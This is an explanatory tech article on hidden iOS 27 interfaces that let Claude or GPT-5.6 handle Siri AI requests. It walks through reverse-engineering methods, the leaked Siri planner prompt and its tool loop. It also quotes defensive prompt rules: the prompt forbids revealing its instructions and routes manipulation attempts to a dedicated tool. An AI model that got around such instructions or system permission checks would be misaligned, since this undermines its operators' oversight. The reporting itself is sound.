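# Hidden support in iOS 27 for running Siri with Claude or ChatGPT

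## What was found in iOS 27, and how Siri AI is built

In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant Siri that runs on large language models. It shipped that September with iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate, the new operating systems for the iPhone and the Mac, but was not available on iPhones in the European Union. Both systems also contain interfaces that let other companies' AI models work inside Siri. Apple had not announced these interfaces or opened them to the public when they were discovered.

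A developer known as pdfu revealed the hidden support on 13 September 2026 with two demonstrations on X. One showed Siri sending a request to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replaced Apple's server model, the large AI model in a data centre that handles Siri AI requests too hard for the device.

### The find and its coverage

The Apple press reported on the posts within a day. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) and AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) both appeared on 14 September. The same day, Lovejoy (2026), in *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI*, wrote on the news site 9to5Mac that "at least some people" would apparently get the option. On 15 September the German site ifun.de published a detailed account by Nicolas (2026), *Siri-Unterbau*, and the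 technology site TechSpot followed with *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026).

pdfu's posts appeared the day before the public release of macOS Golden Gate 27.0, which MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First macOS Golden Gate 27.2 Beta to Developers* (2026) dates to 14 September. AppleInsider reported that the code was in the latest betas, the pre-release test versions for developers. TechSpot, writing once both systems were rolling out, treated it as part of the finished products. The interfaces therefore do not look like leftovers from an early test version that Apple cleaned up before launch.

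The reports give little information about pdfu. TechSpot describes a "coder and reverse engineer" (someone who works out how finished software functions without having its source code) who also posts as mactracker on the MacRumors forums. MacRumors uses the label "code sleuth", and Nicolas writes of a developer and code analyst. None of the three reports gives a legal name or an employer, so the find rests on the demonstrations, which pdfu recorded. Nicolas, TechSpot and a Japanese summary, 男子ハック's *新しいSiri、「ChatGPT」や「Claude」に置き換え可能な設計か* (2026), describe what the posts show, and none of them mentions an attempt to repeat it.

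### How developers read private code

A framework is a package of ready-made code that many programs share. An app that needs a map can load Apple's map framework instead of drawing one from scratch. An interface is the part of a framework that other software can call. It lists named functions, with the data that each one takes and returns. An interface can also list functions that other code must supply. In Swift, Apple's programming language, this kind of list is called a "protocol", and the system can use any code that supplies the listed functions. An app extension is a component inside an app that the system starts for a particular job. Third-party keyboards on the iPhone work this way.

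Apple publishes many frameworks for all developers, including Foundation Models, which gives apps direct access to the on-device AI model and is described in Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. Apple's own software also uses private frameworks, which Apple does not allow in App Store apps. A public framework can also contain private interfaces. App Intents, which apps use to describe their actions and content to Siri, is public and documented on Apple's website, but Nicolas counts one of its interfaces, Model Delegation, as private. Model Delegation carried the request to Claude. The GPT-5.6 demonstration used Inference Providing, a protocol in the system component Model Manager Services.

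Developers can inspect Apple's private code because it ships on every device that runs it. The files contain machine instructions rather than source code, but they keep many function and protocol names because the system looks these up as it runs. A developer can list the names with standard tools, trace which functions call which others, and infer what Apple has prepared. To test the inference, the developer can write a small program containing the functions the system should call if the inference is right, then check whether it calls them. A developer can also insert code into a running program to record what passes through it.

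*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security study of the AI models stored on Apple devices, gives an idea of how much such work can uncover. On a test device running iOS 26.1, the researchers counted 320 model files in 54 groups, including 32 files for voice services, 27 for ranking Spotlight search results, and six for Siri inference. They also used Frida, a tool for inserting code into running programs, to time each stage of a model's prediction. The study covers model files, not the interfaces that pdfu found, but both sit in the same kind of system framework.

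Code is stronger evidence of a planned feature the further the developer has got with it, and a bare name is weak evidence. PhoneArena's *Siri on your iPhone could be getting help* reported one such case, in which a code sleuth found "Google" alongside "OpenAI" in the code of Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for its AI features. In autumn 2025, heise online's *AI not just from OpenAI* described signs in the third beta of iOS 26.1 that Apple would admit more outside models, though it was unclear whose. Nearly a year later, Nicolas still found only ChatGPT in the relevant menu of macOS Golden Gate. Code can appear long before the feature it supports, and Apple can still drop the feature.

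pdfu's demonstrations are better evidence than a name in a file, because the system accepted the outside models and did something with their output. They leave open whether an ordinary iPhone would do the same. TechSpot describes the Claude demonstration as running on a Mac, where owners can install software from outside the App Store and can switch off some of the system's protections. The iPhone gives its owner much less room for this.

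### The models behind Siri AI

Siri AI uses several models, and an outside model replaces only the server model. In June 2026 Apple described its third generation of Apple Foundation Models, a family of five "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device, and the other three run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Apple designed that system not to keep user data or let Apple see it.

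| Model | Where it runs | Size, in parameters | Main work, as Apple describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion | The standard on-device model |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | The most capable Apple devices | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | Expressive voices, dictation, images as input |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Not given | General server requests |
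| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Not given | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Not given | Agentic tool use, complex reasoning |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. A phone's working memory cannot comfortably hold 20 billion of them, so AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the model that is always in memory selects the groups of parameters ("experts") that suit the prompt, and the device loads only those. Other models of this type choose experts for every token (a word or piece of a word), but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model chooses once per prompt and then reselects from time to time while it writes.

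Requests that the device's models can't handle go to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the company's five requirements for the system. A server must process a request without keeping the data ("stateless computation"), and technical means must enforce the system's guarantees. No one, including Apple's staff, may have special access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to check the software the servers run.

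The most demanding work now goes to machines that Apple does not own. Apple has since confirmed early reports of a tier in Google's cloud. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs there on NVIDIA graphics processors, which NVIDIA identifies as its Blackwell generation, under the same five requirements. Apple says its devices will trust only server software that it has cryptographically approved, whoever owns the data center. In the same document, however, Apple says the Google Cloud tier would move "gradually" towards the complete set of protections during a preview period over the summer. Apple's own servers remain in use, and InfoQ (2026) calls the change an expansion rather than a migration, noting that the financial terms, capacity and regions involved remain undisclosed.

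Apple's announcement does not tie Siri to a specific server model. In pdfu's second demonstration, GPT-5.6 took over deciding which steps Siri should take and calling the system's tools. I infer that this job most closely matches Apple's description of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which gives "agentic tool use" as the leading example. It is safer to say that the demonstration replaced Siri AI's server side and kept its screen and voice, since Nicolas reports that Siri still presented the answers itself.

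Apple acknowledges that it used "the technologies behind" Gemini, Google's line of AI models and also the name of its chatbot, to build the new family of models. Apple also did much of the training on TPUs, which are chips that Google designs. Observers disagree on what to call the result. The programmer Simon Willison wrote of "Private Cloud Compute Gemini models", while the Apple news site MacStories insisted that the cloud models are not Gemini models. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* calls them "cousins". That seems fair, since Apple trained and adapted the models for its own devices and servers, but the published documents do not specify which Gemini technologies went into them. Gizmodo cites a reported payment of $1 billion from Apple to Google, but Apple has given no figure.

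None of this puts the Gemini chatbot inside Siri. Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* explained before the new Siri came out that if Apple one day lets users send Siri requests to Gemini, those requests will go to Google's own Gemini service, which is separate from the models Google helped build for Apple.

Apple compared its AFM 3 models mainly with its own earlier ones, so its results do not show how they compare with Claude or GPT. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7 percent. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10 percent. These are large gains, but over a weak baseline. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review for MacStories, Viticci (2026) judged Apple's models "vastly behind" those of the leading American laboratories on benchmarks and could not see Siri AI replacing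 ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge questions.

Viticci nevertheless credited Siri AI with advantages that no rival could match. It is built into the device, has personal context about the user, and can fetch data from apps and act in them. If pdfu's demonstrations are representative, an outside model could get some of that access through Apple's own interfaces, which would combine a stronger model with the part of Siri that competitors lack. Interest in such a choice is older than Siri AI. Lovejoy recalls that when 9to5Mac asked its readers in March 2025 whether Apple should let them pick a chatbot to replace Siri, two thirds of respondents said yes without reservation and only 6 percent strongly opposed it. However, people who answer a poll on an Apple news site are not typical iPhone owners.

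### The existing link to ChatGPT

Siri has been able to pass questions to one outside chatbot, ChatGPT, since iOS 18.2 in December 2024. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), Siri suggests using ChatGPT when it cannot handle a question, and users can also tell Siri directly to ask ChatGPT something. By iOS 26, ChatGPT was also available outside Siri. MacRumors lists it as an alternative to Apple's built-in options in Writing Tools, which edits text, and Image Playground, which makes pictures.

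iOS 27 brought a more visible switch. The system includes a separate Siri app that looks much like other chatbots, with a text field, attachments and a menu of past conversations. It starts with Siri AI, but as Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, found in the June beta, a user who holds a finger on the text field and then taps "Ask…" gets a choice between Siri and ChatGPT. Those were the only two entries. The macOS version of this menu is where Claude turned up in pdfu's first demonstration, and for Nicolas the quick switch to ChatGPT had already hinted that Apple was preparing for more than one outside service.

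### Three things under one headline

In much of the coverage, reporters wrote that users might be able to replace Siri AI with Claude or ChatGPT, which could mean three different things. With Model Delegation, Siri hands a request to another chatbot, much as it already does with ChatGPT. With Inference Providing, an app extension supplies the model that Siri AI runs on, so an outside model does the planning while Siri keeps its own screen and voice. The Extensions menu, which has been reported but is not in the released systems, is a settings area where users would choose outside services for Siri, writing and images.

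Claude appeared in pdfu's first demonstration. The second, which showed Inference Providing, reportedly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A headline about replacing Siri AI with Claude therefore combines the chatbot from the first video with the mechanism from the second. Inference Providing may well accept Claude too, since pdfu wrote about third-party models in general.

The evidence for the menu is separate. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported on 5 May, four months before pdfu's posts, that Apple planned to offer a choice of services, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. TechSpot's article on the find described the settings area first and then pdfu's two interfaces, as if all three were one feature. It also said that Apple had yet to confirm a "tie-up" over GPT-5.6. But pdfu's post mentions only an app extension that uses Apple's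 protocol. A developer with paid access to OpenAI's models could write one without any agreement between the two companies.

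## Handing a request to Claude through Model Delegation

Model Delegation lets an app add a chatbot to Siri, so that Siri can pass it a request and show the reply. pdfu's post with the first video, which 男子ハック reproduces, describes "Claude running as a Siri Extension using the Model Delegation API in App Intents". Apple already uses the word "extension" for ChatGPT. *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, an Apple help page for macOS 27, explains how to switch on "the ChatGPT extension" in the Siri settings.

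*Czy Siri AI można całkowicie zastąpić przez Claude'a lub ChatGPT?* (Kolacz, 2026), published in the Polish magazine iMagazine, gives the most detailed written account of the video. Kolacz and 男子ハック both draw on the MacRumors article, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

### From the "Ask…" menu to Claude

The video demonstration starts in the "Search or Ask" bar on Mac. MacRumors' *macOS 27 Golden Gate Hands-On* (2026) explains that Siri on the Mac is now part of Spotlight, the system's search tool. Pressing Command and the space bar opens one field for both finding files and asking Siri questions. In the demonstration, the user opens the "Ask…" menu and picks Claude, which is not listed in ordinary copies of macOS 27. With the Claude extension switched on, the user can also tell Siri to ask Claude for something.

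Siri then passes the request to the Claude extension. Claude runs in data centres rather than on the Mac, so some program has to send the text over the internet and wait for a reply, but the written accounts don't describe this step. What happens after Claude reads the request depends on the task.

| Stage | Reminder | CSV file |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks | Siri holds the request. The user sees the "Search or Ask" bar. | Siri holds the request. The user sees a conversation in the Siri app. |
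| Siri passes the request on | Claude holds it and works out what the user wants. | Claude holds it and works out what the file should contain. |
| A program carries out the task | Siri has the request again and creates the reminder. | Claude makes the file. |
| Result | A new entry in Apple's Reminders app | A CSV file in the conversation |

### The reminder

The accounts do not give the exact wording of the reminder request, so this example is invented. Suppose the user says, "Ask Claude to remind me to ring the dentist on Friday morning." Claude has to recognise that the user wants a reminder, then separate the task ("ring the dentist") from the time ("Friday morning"), which the Reminders app stores separately. Siri then creates the entry.

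Claude could return this information to Siri as a tool call, a structured request that names an action and supplies its values, in this case a title and a date. Siri would then only carry out the action Claude chose. Claude could instead send back an ordinary sentence, which Siri would process like any other request from the user. Siri's own model would then interpret the request a second time and could reach a different result. None of the written accounts specifies which method Model Delegation uses.

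The hand-back is an inference from the video. Kolacz writes that Siri's creation of the reminder "suggests" that Claude passes a task back when it needs one of Apple's system functions. Nicolas states this as fact. TechSpot adds that Claude handed the task back because it needed access to a system app with potential privacy concerns. That is a sensible guess, but Apple has not explained the design.

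Another possible explanation is that Siri keeps watching the conversation and takes over any request it can handle itself. In *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, Biswas reports something similar from testing the ChatGPT link in the beta. ChatGPT answered when Biswas switched to it and asked "Who are you?", but the next question, "Is it the Siri app?", moved the conversation back to Siri. So the Siri app already had some way of taking a conversation back from an outside chatbot, although the test does not show whether ChatGPT handed the question back or Siri took it. A record of what Claude sent back in pdfu's demonstration would show which happened with the reminder, but the accounts do not include one.

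Siri AI can create a reminder on its own, so this example mainly shows that the route works, rather than why someone would use it. A request that Siri misinterprets but Claude handles correctly would be a better test of what the user gains.

### The CSV file

The second example does give the user something new. CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables in which each line is a row and commas separate the columns. Spreadsheet programs can open CSV files, so a user might ask for a list of expenses as a table and then add up the amounts in Excel or Apple's Numbers.

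Kolacz reports that Claude correctly created a CSV file in the Siri app's conversation window, which Siri itself cannot do. TechSpot writes more cautiously that the video "seems to show" Claude making the file after a spoken request. Both accounts can be true because the Siri app takes typed and spoken requests. TechSpot also reports that Siri AI cannot yet process CSV and certain other file formats.

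Siri has no system action to perform here, and the accounts credit Claude with the whole job. But a language model produces text, and the accounts leave out what saves that text as a file. Anthropic's servers, the extension on the Mac, or the Siri app could do this. If the extension can return a finished file, Model Delegation carries more than written answers, and a chatbot could use it to deliver other kinds of documents too. If the Siri app saves the file, Apple must already have built that function for outside chatbots while leaving it out of Siri AI's own abilities.

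TechSpot generalizes from the two examples that Siri performs tasks involving system apps and Claude completes tasks that Siri cannot do. Two examples are too few to establish that rule, and neither covers a request that needs both assistants, such as making a table and then emailing it to a colleague. Claude would have to create the file and return it to Siri with the instruction to attach it to a message.

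### Compared with the ChatGPT link

Claude appears in Siri "in the same way as the existing built-in ChatGPT extension", according to MacRumors. The user also selects it the same way. To choose ChatGPT on a Mac, as Biswas describes it, the user Control-clicks the text field in the Siri app, selects "Ask" and chooses ChatGPT. The field's placeholder text then changes from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT".

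In both cases the user has to ask for the outside chatbot. MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) reports that Siri no longer suggests ChatGPT on its own, as it did in macOS Tahoe, the previous version, and links the change to Siri AI being more capable. In the accounts of pdfu's video, the user also picks Claude from the menu or names it, and nothing in them suggests that Siri would propose Claude unprompted.

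The clearest addition is that Claude can hand a task back to Siri. Biswas lists answering questions, creating images and explaining what is on the screen among the things users could already ask ChatGPT to do through Siri. Those requests all give the user something to read or look at, while the reminder request changes something on the user's device. This may not be a difference between Claude and ChatGPT, because nobody has reported giving ChatGPT the same reminder request in macOS 27. The built-in ChatGPT extension might also be able to hand a task back if it uses the same interface.

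Biswas also found several inconveniences in the ChatGPT link that Claude might inherit:

- The Siri app returned to Siri whenever the user started a new conversation, left one and came back, or reopened the app. No setting made ChatGPT the permanent choice.
- Conversations held through Siri did not appear in the user's ChatGPT history, even after signing in to an OpenAI account.
- Telling Siri to "Switch to ChatGPT" opened the separate ChatGPT app instead of changing the chatbot inside Siri.

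These findings come from a beta, so Apple may have changed some of this behavior since. The missing conversation history matters most for longer work. If Claude's extension behaves like ChatGPT's, someone who makes a table with Claude in Siri might not find the conversation in the Claude app later.

### What the demonstration needed

The accounts describe no test of Claude on an iPhone, where running unapproved software is harder than on pdfu's Mac.

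Apple restricts Model Delegation with an entitlement, a permission in an app's digital signature that the system checks before it lets the app use a protected function. Developers need Apple's approval to distribute an app with a restricted entitlement. Kolacz and 男子ハック both report that Apple has not opened this one to outside developers. pdfu must therefore have found some way to satisfy or avoid the check on the test machine, perhaps by switching off some of the Mac's protections. The accounts do not describe the method, so another developer could not repeat the test from them alone.

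They also leave out whose software and account connected Siri to Claude. As with GPT-5.6, pdfu could have connected the model through a paid developer account, so the video isn't evidence that Anthropic has built a Siri extension or agreed terms with Apple. Kolacz does mention that the GPT-5.6 answer in the second demonstration appeared in a log on OpenAI's web platform, which suggests the request went through a developer account there. The accounts include no similar detail for Claude and don't identify which version answered.

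A finished product would probably work through the chatbot company's own app. In March 2026, MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reported that iPhone users with the Claude or Gemini app installed would be able to send it questions through Siri. That fits pdfu's description of code that lets apps add Siri extensions. Anthropic would put the extension in its Claude app, and the user would switch it on, much as Mac owners now do for ChatGPT.

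### What developers have asked Apple

None of the reports of the discovery cites an Apple guide to Model Delegation, but developers have been asking for a feature like it. In *Inquiry Regarding Siri–AI Integration Capabilities*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer requested a framework that would connect Siri with assistants such as ChatGPT and give them "operational access similar to Siri's own capabilities". Model Delegation gave Claude less than this in the reminder example, where only Siri had that access.

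A more technical thread on the forum, *App Intents*, asks whether an app can offer Siri AI a single conversational entry point or must describe each of its abilities as a separate action. Separate actions suit a chatbot badly, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask it. Model Delegation looks like Apple's private solution to this problem, in which Siri passes the whole request to the chatbot to interpret.

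The same developer wanted to know how to handle an action that starts immediately but delivers its result seconds or minutes later, and where that result would appear. Claude may well need that long for a large file. The accounts of the CSV example do not include how long it took or whether the user could use Siri for anything else while waiting.

Apple has since let developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI, as Hardy (2026) reported on 3 November in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*. The preview adds custom app actions and multi-step skills, and App Store submissions will open in spring, according to Levytam (2026) in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. With an app action, Siri interprets the request and calls on the app for a particular job, whereas Model Delegation has the outside chatbot interpret the request. Access to app actions therefore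 does not give developers access to Model Delegation.

### The limits of this route

In pdfu's demonstration, Model Delegation adds Claude as a second chatbot beside ChatGPT and leaves Siri AI unchanged. The user still starts in Siri and has to choose or name Claude. Siri shows the result, and if the task involves a system app, Siri performs it. This is much less than TechSpot described when it introduced the find as a way to make a model such as Claude the default AI on iPhones and Macs.

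Siri's control over system actions benefits the user because Claude does not need direct access to the Reminders app, and Apple can place a check, such as a request for confirmation, between Claude's interpretation and the action. But it also means that Claude can only perform actions on the device that Siri supports, however well Claude interprets the request.

Both examples were also undemanding because neither appears to have required Claude to look anything up on the Mac. A reminder request usually contains everything needed to create the reminder, but before Claude could summarise last week's emails about a project, someone would have to find the emails and give Claude their contents. The accounts of the Claude video include no task of this kind. pdfu used Inference Providing and GPT-5.6 for a search through the user's mail.

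## Replacing Siri's server model through Inference Providing

To answer a question from someone's mail, Siri AI has to pick search terms, look through the results and perhaps open a message. When a request is too hard for the device, the server model chooses these steps and the device carries them out. With Inference Providing, an app extension can let another company's model choose the steps instead.

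### How Siri AI works through a request

The device sends the model the user's request, the planner prompt and a list of tool definitions. The planner prompt contains Apple's instructions for how Siri should plan and behave. Each tool definition names an action, such as starting a timer, and lists the values that the action needs. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the device runs the call and sends back the result, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user. MacRumors calls the part of iOS that coordinates this work a "system orchestrator". It can use a toolbox of app actions and the Spotlight index, which is a searchable record of what the user's apps contain.

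The fullest record of the loop is julianschiavo's *siri_prompt.md*, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains a planner prompt from June 2026, the full definitions of 18 tools and the log of one short exchange with Siri. Apple has not confirmed the text, and several commenters asked whether it was real, but it probably is. Notebookcheck reports that Max Weinbach, an analyst who tested Siri in the iOS 27 beta, posted a line that also appears in the file, beginning "You are software; you do not experience emotions". Weinbach could have copied the line from the same place, but the log is stronger evidence. It has a time stamp and an identifier that matches a call with its result, so it looks like recorded traffic rather than a chatbot reciting its instructions from memory. Apple may have revised the prompt before September, so GPT-5.6 may not have received exactly this text.

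In the log, the user types "Hi dnj" on an iPhone. The next entry calls a tool named get_system_info, which returns the time, the language and region, the user's first name, the type of device and whether Siri should answer on screen or aloud. This tool is not among the 18 tool definitions, so the device probably makes the call itself before the model does anything.

The 18 definitions cover a small part of what Siri can do. The prompt also lists more than 130 tools by name only, from pausing timers to sending money, and the model has to call get_tools to load a tool's full definition before using it. Sending every definition with every request would make an already long prompt much longer. In the logged exchange, three of these tools had full definitions from the start: one for modes such as Do Not Disturb, one for users in emotional distress and one for insults aimed at Siri. The device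 may have picked these three by guessing at the meaning of the odd word "dnj". If so, Apple's software narrows the choice of tools before the model receives the request.

Search results and other facts come back as "entities". An entity is a record of one thing, such as an email, contact or place, written in JSON (a text format for labelled data). Each entity has an identifier, which the model can pass to the next tool instead of copying the content. Entities come in three levels of detail. If a search returns only an email's sender and subject, the model has to request the full version before it can report what the email says.

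Apple lets the model search up to three times per request, and each new search has to change something that matters, such as the source or the search terms. Repeating a call with identical values ends the conversation. When a call fails, the error indicates whether the model should retry with other values, explain that the system doesn't support the action, ask the user to do something first (such as unlock the phone), or give up.

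If information is missing, the model calls a tool to ask the user for it. The system itself asks the user to confirm certain sensitive actions, and Apple instructs the model not to ask again. Each search call also has a setting that can end the loop early by making the device show the results without going back to the model. Apple recommends this for simple questions, such as the weekend's weather.

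### GPT-5.6 in place of Apple's server model

In the second demonstration, pdfu connected GPT-5.6 Terra to this loop. The post, which 男子ハック reproduces, describes "an app extension replacing Siri AI's server model". The extension uses the Inference Providing protocol ("inference" means running a trained model to get an output), which is part of a component called Model Manager Services. Judging by the component's name and the demonstration, Siri reaches its models through this component.

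GPT-5.6 received Apple's planner prompt and tool definitions, and it could reply with tool calls that perform actions on the system. The extension presumably sent each request to OpenAI and converted the reply into the format Model Manager Services requires.

男子ハック says the tasks include searching and summarising mail, and sending a message to a contact. The outside model has to read some of the user's emails to summarise them, and a message to a contact reaches another person. Both tasks go well beyond the reminder in the Claude demonstration.

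TechSpot writes that the outside model processes a task and then hands it to Siri to execute. That fits the loop, since a tool call is only a request until the system acts on it. But the model has already chosen the action and its values when it makes the call. In the Claude demonstration, Siri may still have made some of those choices itself.

Users would notice little of the change. They don't pick a chatbot from a menu, and Nicolas reports that Siri still presents the answer in its own interface and voice. In its prompt, Apple first tells the model that it is Siri and later forbids it to reveal its instructions. If GPT-5.6 follows that prompt, it will answer as Siri.

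Only the server model changes. Apple's on-device models presumably still handle the requests they can, so a user with such an extension would get some answers from Apple's models and others from OpenAI's, perhaps with no visible difference between them.

pdfu's choice of GPT-5.6 is not evidence of a deal between Apple and OpenAI, although TechSpot describes a "tie-up". Better evidence would be an extension signed by Apple or OpenAI, or OpenAI's name in the code that selects Siri's model. The older agreement that put ChatGPT into Siri covers a chatbot that users call on separately, not Siri's planner.

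### One request, step by step

The following request is invented, and so are its data. The tool names and the general form come from the June prompt, but the definition below is simplified. Suppose the user says, "Text Maria that I'll be there at the time in her dinner email." The model cannot write the message until it has found the email, and for that it needs the search tool:

```json
{
  "name": "find",
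  "description": "Search the user's apps, the web and live data.",
  "parameters": {
    "query": "text",
    "structured_query": "text",
    "purpose": "use_to_inform_user, use_in_tool or use_to_read",
    "auto_present_results": "true or false"
  }
}
```

The model fills in these values. It sets the purpose to "use_in_tool" because another action will follow the search, and it turns off the direct display of results so that the device comes back to it:

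```json
{
  "name": "find",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "email from Maria about dinner",
    "structured_query": "{\"emails\": [{\"sender\": \"Maria\", \"keywords\": [\"dinner\"]}]}",
    "purpose": "use_in_tool",
    "auto_present_results": false
  }
}
```

The device searches Mail and returns an entity:

```json
{
  "id": "entity_12",
  "kind": "MailMessageEntity",
  "app": "Mail",
  "level_of_detail": "minimal",
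  "sender": "Maria Lopez",
  "subject": "Dinner on Saturday"
}
```

The subject line does not give the time, so the model has to continue. The whole request could run as follows:

| Step | What Apple's system supplies | What the outside model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, the device's state, the planner prompt and the tool definitions | Search Mail for a message from Maria about dinner |
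| 2 | The matching email, with sender and subject | Get the full text |
| 3 | The full text, which gives the time as 7:30 | Draft a message to Maria: "I'll be there at 7:30" |
| 4 | Maria's number from Contacts and a saved draft | Send the draft |
| 5 | A request for confirmation, if Apple's policy requires one, and the sending itself | Tell the user that the message has gone |
| 6 | The display or the voice | Nothing further |

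The outside model can use only tools that Apple has defined, and it cannot skip a confirmation that the system imposes. Within those limits, it interprets the user's request. If it opened an older email from Maria about a different dinner, it could produce a valid tool call with the wrong time. Nothing in the call would cause the device to reject it, and only a user who read the draft closely would catch the mistake.

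### What the interface might be for

MacRumors calls the preparation for outside models "surprisingly deep", and Nicolas concludes that Apple apparently planned for them from the start of Siri's redesign. However, a replaceable model would suit several plans, some of which would never give users a choice of model.

Apple might want to change its own model suppliers. MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, described talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about using one of their models as the "backbone" of Siri. Both companies were training versions to run on Private Cloud Compute, and Apple's tests by then had found Anthropic's models the best suited to Siri. Apple went on to build its third generation of models with Google, and that change of course gives it good reason to avoid tying Siri to one company's model.

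But Apple doesn't need an app extension to change suppliers. It controls the software on its servers, so it could install a different model there without changing how the iPhone connects to them. The model versions that OpenAI and Anthropic were training in 2025 would have worked this way. An interface on the device makes more sense when requests have to go somewhere other than Apple's servers. If an extension signed by Apple connected to a supplier's own data centre, a change of supplier would again be a plausible explanation.

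Internal testing is a more ordinary possibility. A replaceable provider on the device makes it easy for engineers to compare two models using the same prompt, tools and requests, and companies do leave test code in finished products. If the feature were meant for testing, the system would normally accept only extensions with a permission that Apple grants to its own staff, and pdfu would have had to get past that check. Menus for switching providers in Apple's internal versions of iOS would also suggest that it was built for testing.

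Apple could also use different providers in different regions. In China, for example, a local partner such as Alibaba might run the model, and an extension could send requests to its servers while Siri looked the same as elsewhere. Evidence for this would be code that selects a provider by the device's region or country of sale, or a partner's extension that comes only with devices sold there. pdfu's posts, as reproduced in the coverage, mention neither.

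User choice would leave different traces, because Apple would need settings for picking a provider, a consent screen, and rules for developers who want to offer one. The reported Extensions menu would supply some of this, but pdfu's posts don't link Inference Providing to that menu. Apple already gives app developers a choice of models. Apple engineer Christopher Webb told developers that the Foundation Models framework now works with "nearly any LLM", on the device or on a server. Inference Providing looks like a private equivalent for Siri.

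The interface accepts an app extension, which modestly supports the regional-partner and user-choice explanations because outside companies normally deliver iPhone software inside apps. The support is only modest because Apple packages parts of its own system as extensions too. More than one explanation could also be true, since Apple could have built the interface for its engineers and later decided to open it. Installing an extension with an ordinary developer's signature on an unmodified iPhone would test whether iOS refuses it, and with what message. A message naming a missing permission would at least show whom Apple meant to admit.

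### Where a different model could fail

Apple can train its server model on the prompt and tools that Siri uses. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, lists tool calls among the models' abilities. Their training included worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apple again describes combining these methods for the current generation. GPT-5.6 can use tools in general, but OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to train it on Siri's private ones.

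Some of Siri's conventions are unusual enough to cause trouble. In the sample call above, the structured query is JSON written inside a text string, which is why it is full of backslashes. Many models would more naturally send a plain JSON object, and Apple warns against this in its prompt. If the system rejects the call, the model has to correct the format, because sending the same call again would end the conversation.

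In Apple's *Foundation Models Q&A*, a developer reported a failure of this kind in the public framework. The developer had connected an outside model to SpotlightSearchTool, Apple's ready-made tool for searching indexed content, and every call failed. Apple sends the model a written description of the tool and a schema, a formal list of the values the tool accepts and how they nest. The description put the search details at the top level of the call, but the schema put them two levels down, inside a "query" and then a "value". The outside model followed the description, and the framework rejected the result with the message "Failed to parse generated content."

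Apple's own models may never run into this mismatch. The 2025 technical report describes "constrained tool calling" as a feature of the same framework. With this type of constraint, the software running the model blocks any output that would break the schema, so a misleading description can't affect the format. An outside server without such a constraint depends on the model reading the instructions correctly, and here the instructions contradicted each other. The post is about the framework for apps, not Inference Providing, but pdfu's extension also had to make another company's model work with Apple's tool definitions.

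An outside model can also behave differently from Siri even when it produces a valid call. Apple's prompt sends messages about self-harm, child abuse or attempts to manipulate the system to a dedicated tool, which takes over the response. OpenAI trains its models to handle such conversations in its own way, and GPT-5.6 might reply itself instead of calling the tool. Even if the reply were good, Apple would no longer control it, and users might not get the crisis resources that Apple selected. Apple also uses separate guardrail models for different languages, and pdfu's demonstration does not show whether they check an outside model's answers.

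A replacement model would also have to format its answers for Siri. Apple's prompt requires the model to put the essential part of each answer inside a particular tag, and the user starts to see or hear that part as soon as the tag closes. Other tags make Siri show a message bubble, a contact card or a map entry. A model that omitted these tags might give a correct answer that appears late or as bare text. Speed is also a concern, because the invented request about Maria needs five replies from the model, and each would require a round trip to OpenAI.

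Other failures might remain whichever model Siri used. On Apple's developer forum, the developer of a time-tracking app describes asking Siri to rename a running timer. Siri needed to find the timer with one app action and change it with another, but it stopped after the first. After studying the logs, the developer concluded that the planner stops as soon as an action supplies a sentence for Siri to say. GPT-5.6 would stop at the same point if that rule is part of Apple's system, but it might finish the job if the rule comes from the way Apple's model plans. Running the same request with both models would show which explanation is right.

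There may be fewer problems than this list suggests, because Apple wrote the planner prompt in plain English, with worked examples, and today's leading models are good at following long instructions. If Viticci is right that Apple's models lag well behind those of the leading laboratories, a replacement could also plan better than the original, even with a prompt written for Apple's own model. In pdfu's recorded demonstration, GPT-5.6 did work with mail and messages, but a recording doesn't show how often the model fails, and an assistant that sends messages needs a very low failure rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to give both models the same few hundred requests and count how many each completed, how many went wrong and how often each asked a needless question.

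### The two routes compared

Inference Providing gives the outside model far more of Siri's work than Model Delegation does, which makes it both more useful and riskier.

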